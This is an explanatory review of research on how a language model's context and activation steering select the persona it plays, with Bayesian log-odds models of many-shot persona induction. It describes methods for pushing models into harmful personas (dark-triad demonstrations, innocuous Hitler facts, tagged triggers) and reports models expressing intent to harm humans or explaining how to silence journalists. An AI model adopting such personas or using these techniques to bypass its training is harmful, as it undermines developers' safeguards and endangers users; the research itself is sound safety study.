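# Steering a language model's persona through its context, and what persuasion theory says about the limits

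## What does it mean to say that a model infers which character it is playing?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a reply, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often hundreds of times. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The model's context is the text it receives when it answers, which includes the user's question, the earlier conversation with the model's own replies, a company's standing instructions (the system prompt), and any documents or search results. The network does not change during a conversation, so differences between conversations with the same model come from the context and the random choice of tokens.

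Changing a model's context can change its manner, its apparent opinions and its willingness to help with a harmful request. One explanation is that the model infers from the context which character it is playing and answers as that character would. On this account, the writer of the context is supplying evidence. How far the writer can steer the model depends on how much evidence is needed to change its inference, how freely the writer can choose that evidence, and whether the model takes into account that someone chose it. Economists study the same problem between people and call it information design. A sender chooses what a receiver will observe, hoping to change what the receiver believes.

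### Predicting a text and guessing its author

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training, which uses the vast majority of the data, adjusts the network to better predict each next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Post-training then adjusts it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant gives helpful, accurate answers and declines requests that could do harm.

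Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token well, but a good prediction often depends on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with a very small example. Andreas generated 10,000 articles for an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article had a single author, and Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Although the encyclopedia as a whole constantly contradicted itself, 31% of the new articles that the trained network produced were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, close to the share that each type had contributed. The network's internal state tracked the type of author, which a linear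 classifier could recover with 98% accuracy from the state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network off in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas saw something similar in GPT-3, a general-purpose model. In one story, a physicist named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, and GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as new to the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then corrected the mistake later in the text. From such cases, Andreas claimed only that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs and aims, and that real models do so much less cleanly than the toy one.

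*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. Persona and situation together predict the text, so a network that represents the persona will predict the text better than one that does not.

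To say that a model "infers" its character means that, as the context grows, its predictions shift roughly as they would if it were weighing up candidate authors. The word need not imply deliberation. In the toy encyclopedia, the network's internal state also contained the information needed for such weighing. Researchers disagree about how literally to take the comparison in large models.

### The persona selection model

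Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed this line of thought into an account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their account starts with pre-training. Suppose a story has Linda asking her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David wants it too. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what each of them wants and knows. After training on enough text like this, it can simulate a wide range of characters, including real and fictional people and real and fictional AI systems. The persona selection model describes what the network learns in pre-training as a probability distribution over personas.

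The Assistant is one of these personas. A pre-trained model will already act as a crude chatbot if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets the model write the Assistant's lines. One early set-up began the context with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. At that stage the Assistant could still turn out to be many kinds of character, including rude or manipulative ones. Post-training narrows this range. Each training example pairs a request with a response, and makes the kinds of Assistant who would have responded that way more probable and the other kinds less probable. The result is still a distribution over characters, which the context of each conversation conditions further.

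This helps explain some otherwise bizarre results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the model also began to express a desire to harm humans. If training examples are evidence about character, this makes sense, because a person who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The broader change does not appear when the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for the same insecure code, which is consistent with this explanation, since doing what one is asked is not a sign of malice. How much a behaviour reveals about character therefore depends on the circumstances that seem to have produced it, which matters when someone deliberately arranges those circumstances.

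*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests more directly whether traits pass from characters in a text to the Assistant. The experimenters trained models on stories that contained pairs of characters with opposing habits, one more like an AI assistant than the other. The Assistant took up the habit of the character it resembled more. It did so even on the first turn of a conversation, though less often than in longer exchanges. The effect extended to other personas set up by a system prompt and, in models without post-training, to personas established only by a few examples in the context.

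Marks and colleagues claim no originality, and credit Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus (who in 2022 described language models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate) and several others. They do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character who stays the same across contexts. They accept that post-training can teach skills that no persona in the pre-training text had, such as the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, and that a model can fall out of character altogether. For example, when the user's message contained only an unfilled template placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. A model can also simulate a character badly. If it puts 9.11 above 9.9, it is probably failing at the arithmetic rather than portraying someone who is weak at it.

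They leave open whether there is anything to explain beyond the Assistant's character. The views they discuss range from a neutral network, where every goal belongs to some character it runs, to a network that has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that the account may fit less well as post-training grows longer and more intensive. A critical essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of present as well as future AI. An argument about steering can still hold despite these doubts, as long as character explains a large part of what the model does and context can change the character.

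### The arithmetic of evidence

A mathematical form of the idea already existed, for tasks instead of characters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wanted to know why a model that has just seen "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" will complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", when nobody trained it to learn from examples. Their answer was that every document has some hidden organising idea, which they call a latent concept. A model that predicts documents well must infer the concept, and a list of examples gives the concept away. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

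P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

For a simplified kind of synthetic text, Xie and colleagues proved that the weight concentrates on the concept the examples share as the number of examples grows. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the prompt's artificial layout obscures. The layout obscures some information because lists of unrelated facts look unlike most documents in the training data.

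Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to good and bad behaviour. They wrote the model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. For a persona and its alternative the mixture is

P(text) = p · P₁(text) + (1 − p) · P₀(text)

where P₁ gives the probability of a text if the persona is writing, P₀ gives its probability if anyone else is, and p is the prior weight, the probability of the persona before the model has read any context. Two components are enough, since P₀ can pool any number of other characters.

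Context changes the weights. The probability of the persona after the model has read the context is the posterior, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects it to p. The formula is simplest as a statement about log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the persona's probability and the alternative's. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use it in this form:

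log [ P(persona | context) / P(alternative | context) ] = log [ p / (1 − p) ] + log [ P₁(context) / P₀(context) ]

The right side starts with the log-odds before any context and adds the evidence, which measures how much more probable this context is if the persona produced it than if the alternative did.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so items of evidence that are independent given the persona make additive contributions to the log-odds. An item may be a sentence or a demonstration, which is a worked question and answer whose pattern the model is meant to continue. If each item shifts the log-odds by an average of β, then n items shift them by about nβ. With natural logarithms, β is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Wolf and colleagues use β as a lower bound on this average. They call the ill-behaved component distinguishable from the well-behaved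 one if the sentences it would write favour it by more than β each, on average.

Suppose that post-training has left some persona with a prior weight of one in a million, that each demonstration of the persona carries one nat, and that the model starts to act as the persona when the posterior reaches a threshold t of 0.5. The numbers are illustrative. The log-odds start at ln(0.000001 / 0.999999), which is −13.8. A posterior of 0.5 means even odds, or log-odds of zero. The context therefore has to supply 13.8 nats, and the fourteenth demonstration takes the total past that. (The fourteen sample conversations in the early chatbot are a coincidence.)

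| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 10 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 13 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 14 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 17 | +3.2 | 96% |
| 20 | +6.2 | 99.8% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount with each demonstration. The posterior barely changes over the first ten demonstrations, then rises from 2% to 96% over the next seven, so a tester who stopped at five would have seen almost no change. Curves from real models have a similar S shape, although each added example tends to add less evidence than the one before.

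The threshold t is a convenience, since a strict mixture does not switch to the persona at any particular posterior. At a posterior of 31%, it would answer as the persona 31% of the time. An observer would say that the model is now behaving as the persona once the posterior reaches t, and a cautious observer might set t far below one half for a dangerous behaviour.

### Who supplies the evidence

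To treat the writing of context as a form of persuasion, one has to accept three premises:

1. A model's behaviour follows its posterior over personas.
2. Context moves that posterior as evidence moves a belief.
3. Whoever writes the context chooses the evidence.

Together, these claims imply that the writer of the context can choose the character, within limits that depend on the character's prior weight and the strength of the available evidence. Any of these claims could be false. Some behaviour may come from something other than a persona, a possibility that Marks and colleagues leave open. Context may also affect a model through a process that only resembles inference.

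Writers choose the evidence a model sees, and *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) gives an idea of how much that choice matters. It tested models on 99 personas by asking whether they would say statements that each persona would or would not endorse. Guessing would match the persona half the time. Llama-2, a small chat model from Meta, matched it 65.5% of the time with no examples in the context and 79.7% with three random examples. The figure rose to 88.1% when the three examples were the statements with the highest ratio of probability under the persona to probability under the unmodified model. That ratio is closely related to the evidence term in the log-odds formula. It favours statements that distinguish the persona over ones that are merely typical of it, since a remark that anybody might make reveals little about the speaker. The models in this study are small and old, so the gap between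 random and chosen examples is more informative than the percentages.

Several parties usually write into the same context:

- The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, can place its own instructions above everyone else's.
- The operator, a business that builds a product on the developer's model, writes the system prompt for that product.
- The user writes the requests, and may paste in text by other people.
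- The authors of web pages, emails and files contribute whatever the model retrieves while it works. Many of them have no idea that a model will read their text, and a few have written it for exactly that purpose.
- The model contributes its own earlier replies.

Companies rank these parties by authority. Anthropic describes itself, operators and users as the "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance. OpenAI likewise recognises instructions from itself, from developers (its word for operators) and from users. It trains its models to put system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and to trust the output of tools least, partly as a defence against instructions that outsiders have hidden there. Such a ranking determines whose instructions prevail, but even a web page with no authority to instruct the model is still part of the text from which the model infers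 its character.

The model's own replies are also evidence about which character it is playing. A model starts a conversation without a fixed set of beliefs, and, as Andreas points out, each randomly sampled token can add information about the speaker to the context. A reply that is slightly out of character then becomes part of the evidence that shapes the next one. In an exact Bayesian mixture, these effects would cancel on average, because replies typical of the persona raise the persona's posterior probability and replies typical of the alternative lower it. Any single conversation would still tend to drift towards one character or the other.

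The cancelling stops when somebody else writes words into the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and inserted the start of a private thought about a secret goal that it must not reveal. The model finished the thought with "making paperclips", a common goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded such a goal. They think the model more likely drew on the fictional AIs in its pre-training text to find a secret that would suit the character.

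## How does each added example change the model's behaviour?

The running example weighted every demonstration equally, but in real models later ones have less effect. Bigelow and colleagues modelled this decline and derived a formula for the number of demonstrations needed to make a persona's answers more probable than the alternative's.

### Five personas and up to 128 demonstrations

The researchers used five sets of 1,000 questions, each set covering one persona that chat models normally reject. The personas are a psychopath, a Machiavellian and a narcissist (which psychologists call the dark triad), a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. The persona would say half of the statements and reject the rest, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

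A demonstration is one such question with the persona's answer, laid out as an earlier exchange between a user and the model. Bigelow and colleagues put between 0 and 128 demonstrations in the context, asked a new question, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer. They tested 25 counts and averaged the results over 100 random selections of demonstrations at each. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

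For every persona, the average probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply around 50%, and levelling off near 100% before the 128th demonstration.

Bigelow and colleagues also intervened on the network while it ran, using a technique called activation steering. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The steering vector is the average activations for questions with the persona's answer minus the average for questions with the ordinary answer. Adding a positive multiple of this vector at one layer makes the persona's answers more probable, and adding a negative multiple makes them less probable. This let the experimenters change the model's initial leaning toward the persona without changing the context. Positive steering moved the whole S-curve to the left, so the model took up the persona after fewer demonstrations, and negative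 steering moved it to the right.

### From Bayes' rule to a crossover count

The formula starts from the log-odds equation. Call the log-odds before any context b, which is a large negative number for an improbable persona.

To calculate the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a character's log-probability for a series of answers falls in proportion to the number of answers that don't match the character. Every demonstration in these experiments gives the persona's answer, so after N demonstrations the persona has no mismatches and the alternative has N. The evidence therefore grows in proportion to N, which is the straight line in the running example.

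Real models depart from that line. Earlier studies had found that a model's error in predicting the next item of a series falls as a power of the number of items it has already seen. Bigelow and colleagues build this into the evidence. If the nth demonstration contributes A/n^d, where d is a discount between 0 and 1 (they write it as α), then N demonstrations together contribute about

A/1^d + A/2^d + … + A/N^d ≈ [A / (1 − d)] · N^(1−d) = γN^(1−d)

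When d is zero, every demonstration counts equally and γ equals β, the evidence per item. When d is above zero, the average evidence per item shrinks as the context grows.

Steering enters as a third term. Many researchers think that networks represent a concept as a direction among their activations, with distance along it showing how strongly the concept is present. If the log-odds of a persona rise in a straight line along its direction, then adding m copies of the steering vector adds a·m nats, whatever the context contains. It has the same effect as a different prior. The full law is

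log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−d)

The crossover count N* is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach zero and the persona becomes as probable as its alternative:

N* = [ −(b + a·m) / γ ]^(1/(1−d))

As in the running example, the S shape comes from converting log-odds back into probability. A nat of evidence moves the probability by more than twenty percentage points when the odds are near even, but barely changes it when the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

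For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers (b, a, γ and d) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 demonstration counts and 29 steering strengths. They then left out a block of neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the law to the rest and predicted the missing results. Across the five personas, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98 for behaviour and 0.97 for the crossover count. The correlations were similar for two other small models, Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98 and 0.91) and Gemma-2-9B (0.97 for both measures). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also followed the law (0.98), but began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations.

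These correlations strongly support the claim that context and steering add up on the log-odds scale, but they are weaker evidence for the exact form of the discount. The fitting data always included every count from 0 to 128, at other steering strengths, so the correlations don't test whether the law can predict the effect of a longer context from shorter ones. The data are also averages over 100 selections, which can look smooth even if individual contexts switch abruptly at different points. N* therefore describes a typical random selection and could be far off for any particular one.

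The law also has a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too hard, the answers drifted towards 50% even with many demonstrations in the context, and on one other small model steering had no clear effect. Within its range, the law extends to some quite different cases. Its predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.87 for openness, a trait the model already tends to show, and at 0.96 for a task with no persona, where the demonstrations consistently mislabelled the mood of financial news items. That task took far more demonstrations than the personas did.

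### What discounting does to the running example

This table uses the one-in-a-million persona from the running example. The first demonstration still counts for one nat, so γ is 1, but later ones count for less. The discounts are illustrative, not fitted.

| Discount d | Evidence from the tenth demonstration | N* for a prior of one in a million | N* for a prior of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
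| 0 | 1.00 nats | 14 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 nats | 19 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 nats | 43 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 nats | 191 | 430 |

A discount of 0.3 triples the number of demonstrations needed. It also stretches the steep part of the curve, so the rise from 2% to 96% takes about thirty demonstrations instead of the seven it took without discounting.

Discounting also makes the starting value matter more. If the persona starts out a thousand times less probable, the model needs 50% more demonstrations with no discount and more than twice as many with a discount of 0.5. Discounting similarly magnifies the effect of steering. A vector worth three nats would reduce the 43 demonstrations to about 30. But as long as d stays below 1, γN^(1−d) grows without limit, so under this law enough demonstrations will overcome any finite starting value.

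The discount describes how models behave and does not follow from Bayes' rule, which would give independent demonstrations equal weight however many came before. A plausible reason is that the demonstrations overlap, so someone who has read nine callous answers learns little about the speaker from a tenth. If so, a varied set of facts about one character should be discounted less than a long run of similar answers.

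### Harmless facts about a notorious man

In the dark-triad experiments, the demonstrations displayed the behaviour they produced. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that did not display the resulting behaviour. Weird generalisation occurs when training on a narrow set of facts changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. An earlier study had produced it by training models on innocuous biographical details of Adolf Hitler. Berczi and colleagues instead put such details in the context, without training the model.

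Each item was a question and a true answer in the first person, about things like birthplace, daily habits or favourite music. None named Hitler or expressed a political opinion. After giving the model some number of these facts, the experimenters asked one of five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name or mother's name, or one of five open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers of each kind for every number of facts. A second model judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the open answers for alignment from 0 to 100, where a high score means the answer fits a well-behaved assistant.

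Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. The curve was S-shaped, and Bigelow and colleagues' law fitted it well. The alignment score fell as the model identified as Hitler more often, although none of the facts concerned ethics.

How far the score fell is less clear. In their summary, Berczi and colleagues write that it dropped from about 92 to about 53 and that the identity changes after about ten facts. In the main text, they report a score of only 20 to 30 at 32 facts. These figures can both be right if the score kept falling after the tenth fact, but they do not say how many facts produced the score of about 53. The size of the drop also depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to about 74, partly because many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society, are unlikely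 to bring out Hitler's views.

The effect of added examples differed between models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% identification, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Among three open models, Llama changed after the fewest examples, followed by Qwen3-Next 80B and then GPT-OSS 120B. The order depends on the character, though. With facts about the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single fact and levelled off at 70–79%, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts. When the context pointed to the protective Terminator of 1995 instead, both models gave evil answers between 2% and 8% of the time.

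In the full paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine personas and thirteen models. Identification again followed an S-curve, passing 50% after three to ten facts. Models fully adopted harmless characters with almost no misaligned answers, but with harmful characters they expressed the character's typical views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that scores fall because a long run of first-person answers weakens the effect of the model's training, whoever the answers describe.

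A model can take on a character's identity without taking on its values. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models 30 tests of identity and conduct while they played Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader or Marie Curie. Given 32 facts about Voldemort, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Tom Riddle (Voldemort's original name) but declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a two-sentence system prompt set up the same character, it answered the question in Voldemort's voice. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed its behaviour when given the facts. Many combinations of model, character and method changed the identity without much change in values, and none did the reverse. The crossover count for identity can therefore be much lower than the count at which the model starts to do harm, if it ever does.

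One reader of the original post tried to reproduce the effect and got a different result. When given 15 facts in a single user message, Llama generated a comment that someone seemed to be piecing together a person's profile, then wrote about that person instead of as them. The experimenters replied that they had seen similar responses, and that persona induction through context is largely role-play. The layout may matter, because Kim and colleagues presented the facts as conversational turns, which made the answers look like the model's own earlier replies. A single long user message presents the same facts as text about someone else.

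### Why a well-known character is easier to reach

Berczi and colleagues also gave models up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, and saw essentially no change of persona. Facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt did change the persona, though less effectively than facts about Hitler. After 32 facts, 40–60% of the answers related to a president.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with fifteen characters. Ten were historical people, including Charles Darwin, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Average adoption was 10% at six facts, 25% at ten and 50% at 32. The more famous characters reached 80–100% and the more obscure ones stayed at zero, so the gradual rise in the average does not mean that each character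 followed a slower, incomplete version of the Hitler curve. A system prompt describing the character produced 100% adoption across all fifteen, so the model could play the obscure ones, but 32 facts did not lead it to adopt them.

The evidence term in the log-odds formula explains why. Suppose one person in ten would give a certain answer about their childhood, and Hitler certainly would. The answer then multiplies the odds of Hitler against some unspecified person by ten, which is 2.3 nats. Six independent answers of this kind multiply the odds by a million, enough to bring a one-in-a-million character to even odds. (These numbers are invented, so their agreement with the measured boundary of six facts is luck.)

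This works only if the model knows what the character would answer. Its training text includes a lot about Hitler, so it can predict his birthplace and his taste in music, and facts that look unremarkable individually are all evidence that he is the one speaking. For a provincial clerk the model has read nothing about, the clerk's birthplace is no more probable if the clerk is speaking than if someone else is, so that fact and any that follow add almost nothing. Berczi and colleagues make a related point by comparing a broad hypothesis, that one particular person is giving all the answers, with a collection of narrow ones that each account for a single answer. The broad hypothesis gains support because it predicts many different facts at once.

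Even a list of ninety Israeli dishes gives very little evidence for the persona. The ordinary Assistant would name the same dishes if someone asked it about Israeli food, so the persona and the Assistant predict the text almost equally well. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the effect requires a coherent character that is well represented in the pre-training text. The bird names complicate this conclusion, because in an earlier study that Sturgeon and colleagues describe, training a model on archaic bird names made it adopt the character of someone living in the 1800s. The model evidently has such a character available. It seems more likely that a bird name in the context is too weak a clue to reach it, or that the starting log-odds are too low.

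Descriptions of ordinary people have the same weakness. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that describing a participant in a psychology experiment in the prompt made only a minor difference to how well models predicted that person's behaviour. The descriptions were written as short interviews and covered age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results on record. Details like these fit many people who behave differently, while a dozen details about Hitler identify one man whose views the model can reproduce.

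A character's fame does not fully explain how readily a model adopts its persona. Hitler and the Terminator are both famous, yet GPT-4.1 was more resistant than Llama to adopting the Hitler persona and adopted the Terminator persona far sooner than Llama did. Differences in how developers trained each model to treat particular characters could explain this reversal, but these experiments did not test for that.

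### Tags and counter-evidence

Berczi and colleagues showed that a model can keep two separate totals of the evidence in its context, rather than the single total described so far. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as the reply that an AI has no birthplace, and put a formatting tag around the Hitler facts only. When the final question carried the tag, the model identified as Hitler almost 100% of the time. Without the tag, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. The pattern reversed when they tagged the assistant answers instead, so the tag was separating the two characters. A tester who never used the tag could easily have missed the second character.

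They also ran the process backwards, to see whether assistant answers in the context could undo a persona that training had put there. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data), testing it after each one. On their account, training and context add to the same log-odds:

log-odds = starting value + shift from training + shift from context

After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and assistant answers in the context recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered only 14%. This fits the idea that further training moves the log-odds further from zero while the context adds about the same amount of evidence as before.

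In models trained for one or two epochs, the first four to eight assistant answers made the model *more* likely to identify as Hitler, and the rate fell only with further answers. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer layout triggered the persona because it resembled the training data, and that it took more answers for their content to outweigh this effect. If so, an example's format is also evidence about the character, and it can point the opposite way from the example's content.

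In a last experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to play Hitler only when a tag was present, which it did 60% of the time. Assistant answers that carried the tag brought this rate down to 0%, while Assistant answers without the tag raised it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model holds separate posteriors for tagged and untagged text. Separate posteriors would explain why untagged answers didn't lower the rate, but not why they raised it, since evidence about one shouldn't change the other. The model may have treated the untagged answers as more evidence that the tag marks a change of speaker. The rise may also be noise. If each percentage comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fourteen.

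## Is the model really doing Bayesian inference over characters?

The S-curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured are what one would expect from a model that updates a probability over characters, but other processes could produce them too. The curves alone support only the claim that behaviour changes with context roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. They don't show that the network computes a posterior, which would require something inside it to act as a probability and change as evidence arrives. Nor do they show that such a posterior would be over characters rather than tasks, topics or the kind of answer that fits.

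### The martingale test

A rational forecaster cannot expect its forecast to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have reason to change the forecast. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads 15 times in 50 flips. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 16/52, or 30.8%. Another head would raise that to 32.1% and a tail would lower it to 30.2%, but the probability-weighted average is still 30.8%. So if the Bayesian invents the next flip by sampling from its own forecast, adds it to the record and forecasts again, the forecast will on average stay the same, because an invented flip contains no information about the coin. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

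Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave a model a record of 50 coin flips, had it write many possible continuations and checked whether the share of heads stayed level along them. They ran a reference Bayesian model through the same procedure to see how much the share would move by chance. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100, more of them drifted out of it. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. After 100 examples, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over the next 50. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from context in a Bayesian way.

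They expected some failure in long runs, because a model with a 1% chance of slipping at each step has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in 100 steps. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and discarded outliers.

The test also assumes that the coin stays the same and that the order of flips is irrelevant. A model trained on all kinds of text might reasonably assign some probability to a list of digits changing pattern or ending soon. It could then fail the test while doing correct Bayesian inference over a larger set of hypotheses. But some set of hypotheses can be found to fit any predictions, so the Bayesian description is testable only if its hypotheses are specified in advance, as they are in the persona account.

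These tasks involve no characters, so the results are evidence about whether models update coherently but don't show what they update beliefs about. The results still matter for personas because the same averaging property makes a model's own replies cancel out in an exact mixture and limits what a sender can achieve in persuasion theory.

### How large are the errors?

Falck and colleagues asked whether models satisfy the property. In the main reply, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that models violate it and asked how much the violations cost. Their unit is the number of extra bits a model needs, compared with an ideal Bayesian, to encode what comes next. After 256 flips of a coin, the two Qwen2.5 models they tested needed 0.020 and 0.011 extra bits per flip, where a fair coin flip contains one bit. (They first mixed a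 small uniform component into the models' predictions, to rule out probabilities near zero.)

Much of the incoherence takes the form of sensitivity to order. The same examples in a different sequence should lead to the same prediction, and in language models they often do not. Chlon and colleagues proved that the cost splits in two:

average cost of using one order = cost of the prediction averaged over orders + penalty for using only one

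The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if order makes no difference. It comes from the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer, the type of network behind these models. In small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without such signals, order made no difference beyond rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each demonstration cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 but made predictions slightly worse. On a set of exam questions, shuffling eight demonstrations typically moved the probability of the correct answer by 1.6 percentage points.

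By 256 flips, almost any sensible method agrees with Bayes' rule, so results from smaller samples are more informative. In a task with four possible symbols and four examples, the model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies. That gap shrank to 0.001 bits by 256 examples. The results don't distinguish the model from a method that adds one to every count before computing frequencies, but that method is itself Bayesian, with a slightly different prior.

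A low average is also less reassuring when somebody else writes the context. Chlon and colleagues averaged over randomly drawn examples and orders, whereas a sender can look for the order that moves the model furthest.

In later martingale tests, the drift came early. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Settled answers were not necessarily correct, though. On one set of common-sense questions, the repeated answers were 50% accurate without those starting answers, against 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Kim, Lee and colleagues stress that a steady forecast is necessary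 for Bayesian inference but does not establish it. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports a similar brief drift in networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, so the drift is not specific to language.

Opinions still differ on whether to call this Bayesian inference. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent predictions in practice, while *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the Bayesian description as an approximation and filters out generated data that violate it. The measurements are compatible with both positions. Models deviate from exact Bayesian inference, usually only slightly in simple tasks, and at the start of a run they deviate in a consistent direction.

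### Networks with a known correct posterior

Natural text offers no correct posterior to compare a model with, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small networks on puzzles whose correct posterior follows from a formula. In one puzzle, every sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves, and the network has to predict the partner of a symbol it has not yet seen. After k pairs, a Bayesian would spread its probability evenly over the 20 − k symbols not yet used as partners, giving an uncertainty of log₂(20 − k) bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, too many for the network to memorise.

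Agarwal and colleagues found that a small transformer matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. A plain feed-forward network of similar size, which lacks the attention mechanism that lets transformers compare tokens, missed by 1.85 bits. They also tested the transformer on a puzzle with a hidden state that keeps changing. Its error was below 0.0001 bits at the length it had trained on and about 0.03 bits at 2.5 times that length. They claim only that the network's outputs match those of a Bayesian, and they exclude the harder problem of choosing between whole classes of hypothesis.

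That problem is closer to choosing a character, since a character is a way of answering many questions. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) studied it in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. Half of their sequences came from an arbitrary mapping of 16 symbols and half from a structured one, such as a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount. Three pairs that fit a rotation should raise a Bayesian's confidence in the rotation from 50% to 99.5%, because an arbitrary mapping rarely produces three such pairs.

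When each symbol kept the same meaning throughout training, the transformer's implied probability for the rotation was off by 0.04 on average. When the meanings changed with every sequence and a key at the start gave the new ones, the error was 0.92. Making the network 112 times larger barely reduced the error. With another structure, in which symbols swap places in pairs, the error was only 0.003, even though the meanings changed with every sequence and there was no key. In that case, the network only has to detect that an earlier output has returned as an input. The networks failed on a pattern that required both multiplication and addition, even when the meanings were fixed.

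A transformer can weigh evidence almost perfectly when it can recognise the evidence, but otherwise it may not weigh it at all. The same limit may apply to personas, which would fit the finding that biographical facts fail to make a model adopt obscure characters.

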